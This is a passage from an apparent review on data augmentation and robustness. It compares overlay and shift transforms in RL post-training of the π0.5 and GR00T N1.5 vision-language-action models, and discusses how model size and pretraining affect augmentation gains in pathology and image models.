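The pathology studies compare models by a single index, but two models with similar averages can fail under different conditions. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) studied this with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's movements.

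Both models had already learned from demonstrations. Grooten and Vanschoren then trained them in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a robot attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. One part of the system, the actor, chooses the movements, while the critic estimates how well the attempt will go.

They compared two parameterised transforms:

- Overlay blends the camera image o with a random photograph m, giving (1 − α)o + αm. The usual setting was α = 0.5, so half of each pixel's value came from an unrelated picture.
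- Shift adds a border of 10 pixels, filled by repeating the edge pixels, and cuts out a random window of the original size. The picture can move by up to 10 of its 224 pixels in each direction.

Training failed when the actor received images altered by overlay. With altered images for both actor and critic, π0.5 succeeded in 0.8% of attempts at the familiar tasks, compared with 93.2% without augmentation. Grooten and Vanschoren suspect that the altered images led to too many bad actions, after which the training algorithm cut off a large share of the updates.

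They therefore altered only the critic's images in their main experiments. The critic still influences the actor through the quantity

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at time t, V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate for the situation at that time, and γ = 0.99 gives slightly less weight to later rewards. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after a movement, δₜ is about 0.19 even without an immediate reward. The actor learns to make such movements more often. A critic that judges altered images well may therefore give the actor better guidance, although the actor itself trains only on clean images.

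The test consisted of 1,662 altered versions of simulated tasks, with five types of change. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model and transform | Textures | Light | Object layout | Camera position | Sensor noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 95.0 | 95.9 | 92.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 | 73.9 |
| π0.5, overlay | 95.8 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 55.1 | 67.8 | 81.7 |
| π0.5, shift | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 78.9 |
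| π0.5, both | 96.5 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 75.9 |
| GR00T N1.5, none | 90.4 | 87.7 | 62.3 | 39.4 | 50.4 | 66.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, overlay | 87.3 | 88.0 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 59.3 | 66.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, shift | 93.1 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 76.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, both | 87.7 | 91.4 | 67.5 | 42.3 | 55.8 | 69.0 |

π0.5 was weakest under sensor noise, and overlay helped it most. GR00T N1.5 was weakest when the camera moved, and shift helped it most. As with image corruptions, the largest gains came where the transform resembled the test change. Grooten and Vanschoren recommend choosing the transform that matches a model's weakest area.

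Each model's better transform eliminated almost the same share of its failures, 30% for π0.5 and 29% for GR00T N1.5. The average gains were 7.8 and 10.0 points. With overlay alone, however, π0.5, the stronger model, gained 7.8 points and GR00T N1.5 gained nothing. Testing only overlay would have suggested that stronger models gain more, and testing only shift would have suggested the opposite.

Room for improvement explains only part of the difference in gains. Under sensor noise, π0.5 had 59.3 points left to gain and GR00T N1.5 had 49.6, yet overlay added 27.1 points to π0.5 and only 8.8 to GR00T N1.5. Shift added 8.0 points to GR00T N1.5 on the same test, almost as many as overlay, although moving a picture does not resemble sensor noise. The two models also connect images to actions differently, which may affect how much each learns from a transform.

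Each result comes from a single training run. Repeating the evaluation of one trained model changed the average by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T N1.5, but this does not measure how much a second training run would differ. All the tests were in simulation. The rule about weak areas came from the same test results that support it. Following it requires knowing in advance which changes a robot will meet and how well it handles them, so the rule offers little help with an unmodelled shift.

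### Accuracy, robustness, size and pretraining data

People may call a model strong because it is accurate, robust, large or trained on a broad collection of data, but these properties need not go together. GenBio-PathFM had the highest initial robustness index among Filiot and colleagues' ten models but the second-lowest average on the slide-level tasks. UNI2-h had the best overall ranking on the practical benchmarks before fine-tuning but ranked seventh for robustness. Fine-tuning raised UNI2-h's robustness index by 0.151 and GenBio-PathFM's by 0.032, so the stronger model gained less if strength means initial robustness, but more if it means performance on the practical benchmarks.

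The pathology results suggest that a model's initial robustness predicts its absolute gain in robustness better than its performance on practical tasks does. Effective robustness, the measure Taori and colleagues used for photographs, also separates robustness from ordinary accuracy.

The evidence on model size is less consistent. Filiot and colleagues attribute the robustness of the largest pathology models to the scale and diversity of their training data. But the SPECTRA paper cites a study of identical slides from different scanners in which neither model size nor the amount of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. De Jong and colleagues also found that Phikon-v2, which its makers present as a larger successor to Phikon, scored lower than Phikon on their robustness index (0.74 against 0.84). A small model may have less capacity to replace hospital signatures with useful features.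 That could explain why Phikon closed so little of its gap, but the ten models also differ in training data and method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Broad pretraining can reduce the need for augmentation, but it can also make augmentation more useful. On Jeon and colleagues' real-world datasets, augmentation helped pretrained networks but not networks trained from scratch. A pretrained network may already have features for shape and texture, so altered copies mainly teach it which features to rely on. A network trained from scratch has to learn those features from the altered copies.

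With a pretrained model, the measured gain also depends on whether the baseline is the original model or one fine-tuned without augmentation. In a preliminary test in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on sketches and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art. None of the existing robust fine-tuning methods they tried beat the original model on these other images. Their experiment concerns changes to a model's weights, not augmentation, but the same problem can arise with augmentation. If fine-tuning lowers accuracy at a new site from 80% to 70% and augmentation raises it to 76%, the model is 6 points better than with ordinary fine-tuning but still 4 points worse than the original.

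### Does a larger model need stronger transforms?

A larger model that gains little from a transform at one strength may gain more at another. RandAugment uses one strength setting for all its transforms, and in the 2019 paper that introduced it, the best setting on CIFAR-10 rose with both network width and training set size. A wider network can probably learn to handle heavily altered images while losing less accuracy on ordinary ones.

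The result for larger training sets seems to conflict with the theory of Xu and colleagues, in which less distortion is worth accepting as the number of original images grows. But that theory compares only upper limits on the loss, and both results concern test images from the original source. The best augmentation strength for a new hospital depends on how far its images differ from the training images, which does not change with network size.

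Kua and Song used one fixed strength of RandAugment for all their networks on colour images, so they could not test whether the best strength varied between networks. Grooten and Vanschoren varied the strength of overlay, but only for π0.5. Average success under altered conditions was 73.9% without overlay and changed as follows:

| Share of the unrelated photograph (α) | Average success |
|---|---|
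| 0.10 | 77.0% |
| 0.25 | 77.0% |
| 0.50 | 81.7% |
| 0.75 | 80.6% |
| 0.90 | 76.6% |

At α = 0.90, only a tenth of each pixel's value comes from the robot's camera, yet the result is better than without overlay. The critic can evidently tolerate transforms far too strong for most image classifiers, perhaps because the camera's view changes little while the overlaid photographs vary. GR00T N1.5 received overlay only at α = 0.5, where its average did not improve. A weaker or stronger overlay might have helped it, so the apparent difference between the two models could be partly because they have different optimal overlay strengths.
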